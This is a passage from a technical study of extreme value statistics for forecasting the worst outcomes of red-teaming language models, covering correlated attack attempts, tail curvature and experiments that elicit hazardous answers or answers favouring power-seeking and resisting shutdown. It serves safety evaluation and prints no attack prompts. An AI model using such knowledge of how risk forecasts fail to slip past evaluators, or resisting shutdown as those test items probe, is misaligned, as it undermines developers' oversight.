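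With the reset rate and the diffusion constant both set to 1, a single position has the density ½e^(−|x|). The largest of 100,000 independent draws from this density would have a mean of about 11.4 and a standard deviation of 1.3. For 100,000 particles that reset together, the mean is about 5.5 and the standard deviation about 2.9. Very distant positions come mainly from rare long waits between resets, when many particles are far out together, so most of the time no particle is very far out. The positions are uncorrelated even though the particles share their resets, so a red team that found no correlation between its scores would still not have ruled out a common factor.

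### How much lasting correlation is too much

Correlation in a sequence can also fade, but too slowly to meet Berman's condition that rₙ log n tends to zero. Mittal and Ylvisaker showed in 1975 that the maximum can then have a normal limit. Li and Muirhead (2026), in *The maximum of a strongly correlated Gaussian process*, prove this result under weaker conditions.

If rₙ log n tends to a positive constant τ, the limit is a mixture. Rescale the maximum with the centre and width for independent normal scores. In the form that Clusel and Bertin give, it then converges to

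G − τ + √(2τ)·N,

where G follows the Gumbel law and N is an independent standard normal variable. The common-factor model explains both new terms. Set ρ = τ/log n and measure everything in widths of 1/√(2 log n). The shared term √ρ·Z then becomes √(2τ)·Z, and the factor √(1−ρ) in front of the largest Y_i lowers the centre by about τ.

If rₙ tends to zero but rₙ log n tends to infinity, the maximum, centred and divided by √rₙ, converges to a standard normal variable. The original theorem requires rₙ to fall steadily and rₙ log n to rise steadily from some point on. Mittal and Ylvisaker also showed that without some such regularity, rₙ log n → ∞ does not guarantee a normal limit.

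Li and Muirhead replace the steady fall and rise with a condition they call asymptotic flatness. Roughly, the correlation must be nearly constant over all distances between n^(1−β) and n, for some small β. Almost all pairs among n attempts are that far apart, so they have nearly the same correlation, as they would with a single common factor.

Their proof also shows that the best linear predictor of the maximum is a sum of the scores, each weighted by its probability of being the largest. In the equal-correlation model, each probability is 1/n, so the best linear predictor is the average score.

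For a finite number of attempts, the theorems suggest a rough scale. At n = 100,000, log n is 11.5, so a correlation that never fades must be far below 1/11.5, or about 0.09, to be negligible. The equal-correlation formula gives these values:

| Lasting correlation ρ | ρ log n | Mean of the maximum | Standard deviation | Share of the variance due to Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.38 | 0.27 | 0% |
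| 0.01 | 0.12 | 4.36 | 0.29 | 12% |
| 0.05 | 0.58 | 4.27 | 0.35 | 41% |
| 0.1 | 1.15 | 4.16 | 0.41 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 2.30 | 3.92 | 0.51 | 77% |
| 0.5 | 5.76 | 3.10 | 0.73 | 93% |

A correlation of 0.05 would seem negligible in most data, but it causes two fifths of the variance here. The threshold also falls as n grows, from 0.14 for a thousand attempts to 0.05 for a billion.

A common factor undermines the Gumbel law because it correlates every attempt with every other. Heiny, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum of sparsely equicorrelated Gaussian fields and applications*, study normal scores with one score for each pair of items on a list. Two scores have correlation r if their pairs share an item, and zero otherwise. A red team would get a similar structure by building each query from two techniques on a list. With 448 techniques there are about 100,000 queries, and each is correlated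 with only 892 others.

The largest possible r in this structure is 1/2, and the Gumbel law holds for every fixed r below that as the number of techniques, k, grows. It fails only if r approaches 1/2 so quickly that the techniques determine almost the whole score. In the extreme case, the maximum depends only on the two strongest techniques. But the proof requires (1 − 2r)·√(log k)/log log k to become large, and √(log k)/log log k is about 1.4 both for 448 techniques and for a million. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the Gumbel law is accurate for any realistic number of techniques.

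### Exchangeable attempts and de Finetti's theorem

A sequence of scores is exchangeable if reordering the attempts leaves the joint distribution of the scores unchanged. By de Finetti's theorem, the scores in any infinite exchangeable sequence are independent draws from one distribution G_W, given a hidden random quantity W. The chance that n scores are all at most u is therefore the average of G_W(u)ⁿ over W. Success rates that vary between requests lead to the same kind of average.

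Simeon Berman used this in 1962 to find the limit laws for the maximum, and Herrmann, Hofert and Nešlehová (2024), in *Limiting Behavior of Maxima under Dependence*, summarise the result. Choose a reference distribution whose maximum follows the Gumbel law. Suppose that scores from G_W exceed high levels A times as often as reference scores do, where A depends on W. Given A, the maximum has the limit law exp(−A·e^(−z)), which is the Gumbel law moved by log A. Averaging over A gives the overall limit:

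P(rescaled maximum ≤ z) → E[exp(−A·e^(−z))].

The extremal index θ also shifts the Gumbel law, by log θ, but θ is a fixed number no greater than 1. A is random and can exceed 1, so averaging over it usually changes the law's shape as well as its position.

Suppose, for example, that A varies between models and has an exponential distribution with mean 1. The limit is then the logistic distribution, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). At a level that the n attempts exceed λ times on average across models, the chance of no exceedance is 1/(1 + λ), while the independence formula gives e^(−λ). For λ = 0.05 the two agree closely, at 95.2% and 95.1%. For λ = 10, about one model in eleven (9%) has no exceedance, while the independence formula gives 0.005%.

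Leadbetter's theorems do not cover these cases, because his condition D(uₙ) requires distant attempts to be nearly independent at high levels. Herrmann and colleagues study a large family of exchangeable sequences that can be built by multiplying independent draws by a single positive random number and rescaling the results. They prove that, under mild conditions, D(uₙ) holds in this family only if the scores are fully independent.

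In one branch of the same family, the maximum keeps the Gumbel shape. The maximum of n dependent scores has exactly the same distribution as the maximum of n^κ independent scores, for some κ between 0 and 1. With κ = 1/2, the maximum of 100,000 dependent attempts is distributed like the maximum of only about 316 independent ones. A histogram of maxima from many models could therefore fit the Gumbel law perfectly even though the attempts on each model shared a strong common factor.

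### Prompts bred from earlier prompts

Attackers who adapt derive new prompts from the ones that worked best, so their prompts form a family tree. The more closely two prompts are related, the more history they share.

Suppose each prompt is reworded in two ways, and each rewording adds an independent random amount to the score. After g generations there are n = 2^g prompts, and each one's score is the sum of the g amounts added along its line of descent. The correlation between two prompts' scores is the fraction of these amounts that they share. Physicists call this hierarchical correlation and have studied it as the directed polymer problem, in which a chain follows one path down a branching tree of random energies.

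Dean and Majumdar (2001), in *Extreme Value Statistics of Hierarchically Correlated Variables*, derived the distribution of the lowest energy on such a tree. They assumed the random amounts are symmetric around zero, so the distribution of the highest score is the mirror image. The Gumbel law fails most clearly in the tail for unusually low maxima. For independent scores, the chance that the maximum falls y below its usual value shrinks roughly like exp(−e^y), because every score must be low at once. If the random amounts on the tree have the density ½e^(−|x|), this chance shrinks only exponentially in y.

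Two very bad changes at the top of the tree, one in each first-generation prompt, are enough to lower the scores of all their descendants. If the changes have a limited range, many have to be bad together to have this effect, and Dean and Majumdar find that the tail again falls as steeply as the Gumbel shape requires.

The chance that all n scores are below zero, their average value, is 2^(−n) for independent symmetric scores, but on the tree with exponential changes it falls much more slowly, like n^(−5.5).

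Correlation can also change the centre and upper tail of the maximum's distribution. Majumdar and colleagues give the average maximum after g generations as vg − (3/(2λ*))·log g to leading order, where v and λ* are constants that depend on the distribution of the changes. If the scores were independent but each had the same distribution as before, the coefficient of log g would be a third as large, so shared ancestry lowers the average maximum. In the closely related case of normal scores whose correlation falls with the logarithm of distance, the chance of a maximum z above the usual value shrinks like z·e^(−z) instead of the Gumbel law's e^(−z). Maxima far above the lowered centre are therefore more common than a Gumbel fit would suggest.

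The tree is only a structural comparison with bred prompts. Real attackers breed from their most successful prompts, which makes some branches much larger than others and pushes scores upwards. A change that helps one prompt may do nothing for another, and prompts from older generations also count towards the maximum. But the argument about early changes requires only that prompts inherit those changes. If one starting prompt in ten is so poor that all its descendants stay weak, a red team that breeds all its prompts from one starting prompt has a 10% chance of a falsely reassuring result, however many descendants it tests. With five independently chosen starting prompts, the chance that all are this poor is one in 100,000.

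### Whether shared weights make attempts dependent

All attempts on one model run against the same weights. Those weights act as a common factor only if they can differ between the evaluation and the deployment being forecast.

Suppose first that the developer deploys exactly the model the red team tested. The weights are then constant, so independently drawn queries have independent scores. Any unusual weakness in the model affects the evaluation and deployment sets alike, and the tail line already includes it. Adding an allowance for the model's unknown strength would count the same uncertainty twice.

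Before the test, W is uncertain even though it is fixed, because the developer doesn't know the model's weaknesses. The evaluation set removes most of this uncertainty. In the equal-correlation model with ρ = 0.2, the average of 1,000 evaluation scores determines the shared term √ρ·Z to within about 0.03. This reduces the standard deviation of the forecast for the maximum of 100,000 further attempts from 0.51 to 0.24, and the remaining variation follows the Gumbel law. A weakness too rare to appear in the evaluation set can still make the forecast badly wrong, but that is a problem with the estimated tail and would exist even if the attempts were independent.

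A reason to treat the model as unknown is that testing is meant to teach the developer about later attempts. It could not do so if the scores were independent draws from a distribution the developer already knew. Testing is informative because all attempts share a distribution that is uncertain. Biroli and colleagues describe the same situation in physical terms: variables that are independent for a fixed parameter all become correlated with one another after averaging over the parameter. For an untested model, the scores are therefore exchangeable, and the correlation between two scores does not weaken with the number of attempts between them.

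This framing matters in practice because developers often retrain the model, change its standing instructions, or add a filter after the red team has tested it and before they deploy it. Each change can produce a new value of W, and even a million attempts on the old version provide only one draw from the distribution of W.

Both framings are correct, but they answer different questions. Holding the model fixed is right for forecasting its future failures from its own attempts. Treating it as random is right for carrying a fit over to a new version, a new safeguard or another model. In the equal-correlation model with ρ = 0.2, the errors in forecasting the maximum of 100,000 attempts are as follows, if the forecaster knows the tested model's Z exactly:

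| Model the forecast is about | What the forecaster uses | Standard deviation of the error |
|---|---|---|
| The tested model | Its own Z | 0.24 |
| A close successor, whose Z has correlation 0.9 with the old one | The tested model's Z | 0.32 |
| An unrelated model | The average over many models | 0.51 |
| An unrelated model | The tested model's Z | 0.68 |

For an unrelated model, reusing the old fit gives a worse forecast than using the average over many models. Even for a close successor, the error is about a third larger than for the tested model. A new safeguard could increase the error by more than this, because it might change the slope of the tail line as well as shift the scores.

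The red team needs attempts on several models to estimate how much models vary. Given Z, the scores from a single model are independent, with mean √ρ·Z and variance 1 − ρ, so they look like an ordinary independent sample whether ρ is 0 or 0.2.

Pooling those attempts and fitting one tail line does not solve the problem, because the weakest models supply most of the high scores. Suppose each model has the running example's slope of −2, and models differ by a normally distributed shift in elicitation score with a standard deviation of 1. The pooled share of queries above a high level is then e², or about 7.4, times the median model's share. For 100,000 queries, the pooled line forecasts a worst-case elicitation probability of 0.95, while the median model's own line forecasts 0.87.

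A better method is to fit each model separately and treat the fits as a sample whose size is the number of models. With five unrelated models, the estimated standard deviation between models has a relative error of about 35%, however many attempts the red team makes on each.

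## How many attempts are needed before the Gumbel law is accurate

The Gumbel law is a limit, so for a finite number of attempts it is usually an approximation, even if the attempts are independent. If the forecaster knows the tail of the distribution of a single score, the approximation can be good with a thousand attempts. But the forecaster usually has to estimate the tail from an evaluation set and extend it to rarer queries, which takes far more data.

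### Normal scores

The Gumbel law's error can be measured as the largest gap, over all levels, between the true chance that the maximum stays below a level and the chance the law gives. For n independent normal scores, this error shrinks only like 1/log n. At that rate, going from a thousand attempts to a million only halves the error. Peter Hall proved in 1979 that no choice of centre and width makes it shrink faster (recounted in Lei, Ma and Tian, 2025, *Revisit on the convergence rate of normal extremes*).

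The choice of centre and width still makes a large difference at realistic n. *On the norming constants for normal maxima* (Gasull, Jolis and Utzet, 2013) computes the error for several choices. One of the best uses the exact score b that one draw in n exceeds as the centre and b/(1 + b²) as the width. Hall's choice replaces the normal tail with a simpler formula. The first two error columns below come from the paper's figures, interpolated for the two larger values of n. The last column shows how the better choice performs at a high level.

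| Draws n | Error with the exact centre | Error with Hall's choice | True chance of exceeding the level to which the Gumbel law gives 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.015 | 0.053 | 0.45% |
| 100,000 | 0.010 | 0.031 | 0.62% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.007 | 0.022 | 0.71% |

An error of 0.015 hardly matters when estimating the typical size of the maximum. It matters more when setting a safety margin, because the chances involved are small. With 1,000 normally distributed scores, the Gumbel law gives a chance of more than 2% for a maximum whose true chance is 1%. This error is at least cautious, since it overstates the risk.

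Textbooks usually give an explicit formula for the centre, √(2 log n) minus a small correction. Lei and colleagues prove that with this formula the error shrinks even more slowly, approaching (log log n)²/(16e log n). This result also holds only in the limit. At n = 1,000, the expression for the error gives 0.012, while direct calculation gives 0.048.

For finite n, another member of the extreme value family fits the maximum of n normal scores better than the Gumbel law does. All three limit laws can be written as exp(−(1 + ξz)^(−1/ξ)), where ξ is the tail index, and this becomes the Gumbel law as ξ tends to 0. Lugrin, Davison and Tawn (2019), in *Penultimate analysis of the conditional multivariate extremes tail model*, give the best ξ for n normal scores as about −1/(2 log n), which is −0.07 for a thousand scores and −0.04 for 100,000. Using this value instead of 0 reduces the error to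 the order of 1/(log n)². According to *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* (2020), estimates from real samples also tend to be closer to this finite-sample value than to the limit. A slightly negative estimate of ξ therefore doesn't prove that scores have a hard upper bound.

### Corrections to the Gumbel law

Zarfaty, Barkai and Kessler (2020), in *Accurately approximating extreme value statistics*, calculate the error for a wide range of tails. They write the distribution of one score as

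F(x) = exp(−e^(−L(x))).

The largest of n independent scores then has the distribution

F(x)ⁿ = exp(−e^(−(L(x) − log n))).

If L were a straight line, this would be the Gumbel law for every n, so the whole error comes from the curvature of L. Let b be the score at which L equals log n, and let the width a be 1/L′(b). A Taylor expansion around b gives

L(b + az) = log n + z + c₂z²/2 + c₃z³/6 + …,

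where c₂ = L″(b)/L′(b)² and c₃ = L‴(b)/L′(b)³. Substituting this into F(x)ⁿ, and writing G(z) for the Gumbel law, gives

P(maximum ≤ b + az) ≈ G(z) × [1 + c₂(z²/2)e^(−z) + c₃(z³/6)e^(−z) − c₂²(z⁴/8)e^(−z)(1 − e^(−z))].

The term with c₂ alone is the first correction. Its shape is the same for every score distribution, but its size varies. For a tail that falls like e^(−x^ν), c₂ is about (ν − 1)/(ν log n). It is zero for an exponential tail (ν = 1), positive for lighter tails and negative for heavier ones. The last two terms form the second correction, which shrinks like 1/(log n)².

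The Gumbel law needs almost no correction when the tail is exponential, so Zarfaty and colleagues change the variable to make it exponential. If x has a tail like e^(−x^ν), then x^ν has a tail like e^(−x). For normal scores, this means squaring them. The largest of several positive scores also has the largest square, so one can apply the Gumbel law to the squares and convert the result back.

They tested this on four distributions, using 100 draws for ν = 2 and ν = 1/2, and 500 draws for ν = 5 and ν = 1/5. The change of variable reduced the first correction to the density of the maximum from about 10% of the Gumbel density's peak to about 1%.

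A red team would have to find the right power from its data. Zarfaty and colleagues demonstrated a procedure for this on 100,000 simulated maxima, but a red team with one evaluation set has only one maximum. Choosing the power by convention is risky. Wadsworth, Tawn and Jonathan (2010), in *Accounting for choice of measurement scale in extreme value modeling*, analysed North Sea wave heights and got a tail index of −0.12, which implies a highest possible wave. Squaring the same heights before the analysis gave an index of 0.11, which implies a heavy tail with no limit, and raised the estimated height of a once-in-a-century sea state from 14.7 to 16.3 metres.

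The elicitation score is also a choice of scale. Wadsworth and colleagues propose a method that estimates the power together with the tail, but it requires positive values. It would need adapting for elicitation scores, which are negative whenever the elicitation probability is below 0.37.

### Why a curved tail misleads a straight line

The maximum of the normal scores in an earlier example follows the Gumbel law, but a tail line overestimates it. For a tail like e^(−x^ν), Majumdar and colleagues give the width of the maximum's distribution as roughly proportional to (log n)^(1/ν − 1). As n grows, this width shrinks if ν is above 1 and increases if ν is below 1, but using a tail line assumes that it stays constant.

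Let q(t) be the score that one query in e^t exceeds, so that t is the logarithm of the number of queries. A tail line extends q from log m to log n as if it were straight. To a first approximation, the forecast is too high by

−½ q″ × (log n − log m)².

*Asymptotic behavior of the extrapolation error* likewise treats the error as the remainder of a first-order Taylor expansion. If q″ is constant, extending the line a thousandfold causes nine times the error of extending it tenfold. The forecast is too high if the tail is lighter than exponential, because q bends downwards, and too low if the tail is heavier, because q bends upwards.

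In the running example, one query in 100 scores above −1.50 and one in 1,000 above −0.35. Suppose three models match these two scores exactly but have differently curved tails, with q(t) equal to a constant plus a multiple of √t, t or t². These correspond to ν = 2, 1 and 1/2. Only the middle one has a straight tail, so its column is also what a tail line would forecast for all three:

| Number of queries n | Worst-query risk, lighter tail | Worst-query risk, straight tail | Worst-query risk, heavier tail |
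|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| 100,000 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.95 | 0.99 | above 0.999 |

On the tail line, one in 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 0.87. The rate is one in 400,000 with the lighter tail and one in 23,000 with the heavier tail.

An evaluation set of 1,000 queries could not distinguish these three models. Between the one-in-100 and one-in-1,000 levels, where the ten fitted points lie, the three curves differ by less than 0.1 in score, while chance alone moves the third-highest of 1,000 scores by about 0.3. A good fit in this range is therefore no evidence that the line stays straight beyond it.

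One remedy is to fit a more flexible tail. *Approximation of high quantiles from intermediate quantiles* (2013) proposes a continuous range of tail shapes for cases where the Gumbel limit allows only an exponential one. But a forecaster then has to estimate the tail's shape as well as its slope, and the shape is much harder to estimate.

### Tail shape in language model scores

Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, measured how hard it is to estimate tail shape with real language models. Zhou tested whether two models with similar average toxicity could differ in tail index. Four open-weight models each received 30,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings for models to continue. Detoxify, an automatic classifier, scored each continuation's toxicity from 0 to 1. These scores measure the severity of single responses rather than elicitation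 probabilities, but the statistical problem is the same.

For each model Zhou took the scores above a high threshold and fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which they exceeded it. This distribution has a width and a tail index ξ, and it gives a straight tail line when ξ = 0. Before the full runs, Zhou fixed five conditions, called gates, that any comparison of two models had to meet:

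- The two models' mean scores are nearly equal.
- The averages of their worst tenth of scores are nearly equal.
- Each model has at least 500 scores above the threshold.
- A goodness-of-fit test does not reject the fitted distribution for either model.
- Each estimate of ξ changes by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves by two percentage points.

A pair that passed all five also needed a difference in ξ of more than 0.10 and confidence intervals that did not overlap. No pair met all these requirements, but three results looked like discoveries at first.

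The first came from a pilot with 2,000 prompts, in which Zhou compared Qwen2.5-3B with a copy that had random noise added to its inputs. The tail indices were 0.69 and 0.97, a difference of 0.28, and both fits passed the goodness-of-fit test. With 30,000 prompts, the indices were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of 0.009. The pilot had only 100 scores above its threshold, so the standard error of the 0.28 difference was about 0.26, which puts the difference about one standard error from zero.

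The second concerned heavy tails. Scores cannot exceed 1, so they cannot have extremely heavy tails, but the estimated tail indices on the original scale were around 1 for all four models, which would imply such tails. The goodness-of-fit test rejected three of the four fits. For Mistral-Nemo, raising the threshold from the top 5% of scores to the top 1% changed the estimate from 1.21 to −1.01, because many of its highest scores were just below 1.

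Zhou then applied the logit transform, log(s/(1 − s)), which stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line. All four models passed the goodness-of-fit test at the top 1%, with tail indices close to the Gumbel value of 0:

| Model | ξ on the original scale, top 5% | ξ after the logit transform, top 1% | 95% interval after the transform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.91 | −0.004 | −0.13 to 0.11 |
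| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.98 | −0.055 | −0.23 to 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.93 | −0.099 | −0.22 to −0.01 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 1.21 | −0.179 | −0.27 to −0.09 |

The transform also explains why the scores look heavy-tailed until they approach their upper bound of 1. When s is small, it is nearly the exponential of its logit, and the exponential of a variable with an exponential tail has a power-law tail.

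The elicitation score avoids the ceiling in the same way, because ψ and the logit are nearly equal when p is close to 1. But neither scale can restore information that a classifier has lost. In Zhou's examples, Detoxify scored a violent threat in a story 0.9956 and a football fan's rant 0.9951. The logit transform magnifies such small differences near 1, whether or not they reflect a difference in severity.

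The transformed fits support the Gumbel law only roughly. The top 1% of 30,000 scores is about 300 scores, which is below the protocol's minimum of 500. Two of the four tail-index intervals also exclude zero. Those two models could still have Gumbel-type tails, because normal scores have a finite-sample tail index of about −0.13 at the one-in-100 level. But a tail line would then overestimate their worst scores, as it does for the lighter tail in the example above.

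The third false discovery depended on the threshold. With logit scores and a threshold at the top 3%, Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B passed the first four gates and differed in tail index by 0.139, with intervals that did not overlap. At the top 5%, 4%, 2% and 1%, no pair passed. Qwen's estimate also moved by more than 0.05 between neighbouring thresholds, so the result failed the stability gate.

Zhou repeated the analysis with a score that has no ceiling, the average surprisal of each word in the response under a second language model. The goodness-of-fit test rejected every fit. The highest scores came from a mixture of computer code, web page boilerplate and garbled endings, and no single tail shape described them all. A red-team set that mixes several kinds of attack might have the same problem, and changing the scale would not fix it.

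### How many high scores a tail index needs

Zhou gives a formula for the number of exceedances needed to tell two tail indices apart. For two models with the same number k of independent exceedances and tail indices near ξ, the difference between the estimates has a standard error of about (1 + ξ)√(2/k). To detect a true difference Δξ at the 5% significance level with 80% probability, one needs

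k ≥ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + ξ)²/(Δξ)².

Near ξ = 0, the number of exceedances needed per model is about 15.7/(Δξ)². Detecting a difference of 0.10 takes about 1,570 exceedances per model, or 31,400 prompts if the threshold is at the top 5%. Detecting a difference of 0.05 takes four times as many. Zhou's protocol is stricter than the test behind the formula. In simulations with about 1,500 exceedances, it accepted a true difference of 0.10 only about 46% of the time and a difference of 0.15 about 90% of the time.

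A difference of 0.10 in ξ changes a forecast substantially. If we extend the tail from the running example's one-in-100 score to one query in 100,000, using the example's width, the forecast elicitation probability is 0.69 with ξ = −0.1, 0.87 with ξ = 0, and 0.97 with ξ = 0.1.

Checking whether one model's tail index is zero takes half as many exceedances, because only one estimate is uncertain. To detect a departure of 0.10, a red team would need about 785 scores above its threshold. If one score in 100 exceeds the threshold, that takes about 78,500 queries. An evaluation set of 1,000 has only about ten scores that high. A red team of ordinary size therefore has to assume that the tail is straight rather than test this, and curvature is only one of several sources of forecast error.

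These numbers assume that exceedances are independent. If they come in groups of ten near-copies, 1,570 of them carry about as much information as 157 independent ones, enough to detect only differences of about 0.32 or larger. Detecting a difference of 0.10 would then take about 15,700 exceedances. With looser clusters, the extremal index alone is not enough to work out the correction. *Some aspects of extreme value theory under serial dependence* (2007) describes sequences in which the variance of the estimated tail index depends on the extremal index, the sizes of the clusters, and how the scores within a cluster are related.

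## Experiments that tested Gumbel forecasts on language models

Three research teams have forecast the worst behaviour of real language models from small samples of queries. Two teams, Jones and colleagues and Schwarzer and Niekum, extended a tail line to queries rarer than any they had tested. Angell and colleagues instead used the distribution of the tested queries directly. Many forecasts were close, but some were wrong by several orders of magnitude. The experiments reveal little about dependence, because the evaluation queries were almost always random draws from the same source as the deployment queries.

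### The first test of the tail line

Jones and colleagues published the first test in February 2025. They chose 19 hazardous topics, ten chemical and nine biological, with one harmful question about each. For each question, they gave a fixed instruction to a variant of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful and separately sampled 100,000 queries from it. They discarded any query that contained the answer's key word, since a real attacker would not know it. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model behind each.

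For each topic and model, the researchers split the queries into as many non-overlapping pairs of evaluation and deployment sets as would fit. Evaluation sets had m = 100 to 1,000 queries, and deployment sets had n = 10,000 to 90,000. The researchers used each evaluation set's tail line to forecast the worst-query risk, then compared the forecast with the highest elicitation probability in the paired deployment set. Only one pair per topic fits at n = 90,000, so each result at that size is based on at most 76 forecasts.

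The baseline was a log-normal fit, which computes the expected maximum of n draws from a normal distribution fitted to all m elicitation scores. The table gives the mean absolute error in orders of magnitude, averaged over the deployment sizes. An error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Evaluation queries m | Error of the tail line | Error of the log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
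| 100 | 2.02 | 2.41 |
| 200 | 1.70 | 2.40 |
| 500 | 1.63 | 2.35 |
| 1,000 | 1.34 | 2.33 |

Over all sizes, the errors average 1.7 for the tail line and 2.4 for the log-normal fit. The two methods use different scores, but both are consistent with the Gumbel law, because the maximum of normal scores also follows it. The log-normal fit uses the whole evaluation set, most of which contains little information about the tail, so ten times as much data barely improved it. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail line.

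The tail line came within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk in 72% of cases, and in 86% of cases when the team used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. But the mean error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% of forecasts must have missed by at least 3.4 orders of magnitude on average. A developer who relies on one such forecast therefore has a substantial chance of a very large error.

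These errors look worse partly because the probability p of one exact harmful sentence is tiny. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that a given error in the elicitation score causes an error in log p roughly proportional to the size of log p. An error of 0.1 in the score changes a p of one in a billion by a factor of seven, but changes a p of 0.5 only to 0.53.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the behaviour frequency, which is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold between 0.1 and 0.9. They used the probability of the answer's key word, which is usually higher than that of the whole sentence, and made forecasts only when fewer than one query in m passed the threshold. In separate tests, they wrote about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that turn a general model into, say, a sales or medical assistant. They asked the model multiple-choice questions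 in which one answer was misaligned, such as seeking power or resisting a shutdown. Here p was the probability that the model chose the misaligned answer.

| Forecast | Error of the tail line | Error of the log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, hazardous topics | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, hazardous topics | 0.80 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, hazardous topics, m = 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
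| Worst-query risk, misaligned answers | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned answers | 1.05 | 4.1 |

The log-normal fit was especially inaccurate for behaviour frequency, because a modest error in the height of a tail produces a large error in how often queries reach a fixed height. For the hazardous topics, averaging the tail line's forecasts over many random evaluation sets halved its error, to 0.38, so much of the error came from which queries happened to be in the evaluation set. Averaging over more sets of the same size would not remove the rest.

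The aggregate-risk test used up to 500,000 deployment queries, but the team drew them with replacement from the same 100,000 queries, so it did not test whether the tail stays straight beyond the one-in-100,000 level.

The small errors for misaligned answers may also make the forecasts look more accurate than they are, because many questions were easy to forecast. On questions where no evaluation prompt had made the misaligned answer more likely than not, the tail line's worst-query error rose to 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the log-normal fit. When the team combined ten questions into one measure, the tail line's average error in probability was 0.07, slightly larger than the log-normal fit's 0.06.

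A smaller experiment came closer to measuring real harm by sampling 100 to 500 responses per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counting how many contained the key word, rather than computing the probability of a fixed text. For deployment sets of up to 10,000 queries, the worst-query error was 0.17 orders of magnitude. Using the highest elicitation probability in the evaluation set as the forecast gave an error of 0.47. When that probability was below 0.5 but the deployment maximum was above 0.5, the tail line predicted the crossing 75% of the time.

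### Why these results do not measure dependence

Each forecast for a hazardous topic concerned one request and one instruction. These common factors were the same for evaluation and deployment, so the fitted line already included their effect. Given these factors, the queries were independent, and the evaluation and deployment distributions were identical by design.

The experiment therefore tested whether the tail stays straight between m and n, and how much accuracy the forecast loses by relying on ten points. It could not show what happens when a few templates supply most of the evaluation set, or when attackers learn from earlier attempts. It also never mixed requests, so differences between requests could not affect a forecast.

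The system prompts were structured more like an ordinary red-team set. Jones and colleagues generated 35 prompts for each of 2,835 combinations of domain, tone, specificity and use of examples. Prompts from the same combination probably get similar scores. But a random evaluation set of 1,000 has on average only one prompt for every three combinations, so most of its prompts are the only one from their combination. A red team that instead tested all 35 prompts from each of 29 combinations would have about as many prompts but much less information about the other combinations.

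### Rank noise, curvature and occupancy

Schwarzer and Niekum split the error of a tail-line forecast into three terms, assuming independent draws:

forecast score − highest deployment score ≈ rank noise + curvature − occupancy.

They measure each term in units of the tail's local slope at the one-in-m level. This slope is how much the score rises when queries become e times rarer. For a straight tail, it equals the width of the Gumbel law, which is 1/2 in the running example.

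Rank noise remains even when the tail is exactly straight. A red team can see that a score is the third-highest of 1,000, but it can only estimate how rare such a score is. Each of the ten points is therefore plotted at a slightly wrong rarity, and extending the line magnifies these errors. Measured in widths, rank noise has the same distribution for every model, because that distribution depends only on the number of fitted points, the rarities assigned to them, and the ratio n/m.

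With the usual ten points, rank noise makes forecasts too high on average, by about 0.8 widths when n is 10 times m, 1.5 when it is 100 times m, and 2.3 when it is 1,000 times m. Schwarzer and Niekum confirmed these values with a million simulated evaluation sets. In the running example, with m = 1,000 and n = 100,000, the average forecast score would be 3.0, an elicitation probability of 0.95. The average maximum would be 2.24, a probability of 0.90.

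The bias has two main causes. First, the method assigns the i-th highest score the share i/(m + 1), which is correct on average, but the fit uses the logarithm of this share. Because the average of a logarithm differs from the logarithm of an average, the method treats the highest scores as more common than they typically are. Second, the regression predicts the log share from the score, and the forecaster then solves the line for the score. This makes the forecast score rise faster as queries get rarer than it would if the regression predicted the score from the log share. These effects may explain why the forecasts that Jones and colleagues used to choose between red-teaming models tended to be too high, and more so for longer extrapolations.

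A red team could easily mistake this bias for dependence between queries. When n is 100 times m, the formulas of Schwarzer and Niekum imply that replacing n with about 0.31n would make the forecast correct on average, even if the queries were independent. A team that compared old forecasts with later results might therefore conclude that the extremal index is about 0.31.

The random scatter is larger than the bias. For m = 44 and n = 891, the sizes in one of the experiments, rank noise has a standard deviation of about 3.1 widths and a root-mean-square size, including bias, of 3.2 widths. No forecast that uses only the ten highest scores, and that shifts and scales with them, can reduce the root-mean-square size below about 2.3 widths.

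Curvature is the error, already described, from extending a straight line along a bent tail. Unlike rank noise, it depends on the model.

Occupancy is the error from a rare kind of query that appears in deployment but not in the evaluation set. Its size is the amount by which the best query of the rare kind beats the best query of the common kinds, or zero if it doesn't. If the rare kind makes up a share ε of all queries, the chance that evaluation misses it and deployment includes it is

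(1 − ε)^m × [1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ].

With m = 1,000, n = 100,000 and a share of one in 10,000, this chance is about 90%. When this happens, the ten highest evaluation scores all come from common kinds of query, and they can form a perfectly straight line unrelated to the queries that will matter.

### What a correction for weak dependence can change

Correcting for clustering by replacing n with nθ lowers the forecast by log(1/θ) widths. For clusters of ten, the reduction is 2.3 widths, less than one standard deviation of rank noise in the example with 44 evaluation queries. Even if the correction is right, it may make little visible difference to the accuracy of a single forecast.

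When evaluation queries are clustered, rank noise no longer has the same distribution for every model, and changing n does not reduce the extra scatter. A red team can only widen its error margin or collect more varied queries.

Schwarzer and Niekum compare several possible fixes by the terms they affect. The first four rows below follow their analysis, and the last row applies the same reasoning to the extremal index.

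| Change to the forecast | Rank noise | Curvature | Occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the line to more scores | Usually less scatter | May get worse, because the line covers more of the bend | No effect |
| Assign different rarities to the ten scores | Can remove the bias but not the scatter | No effect | No effect |
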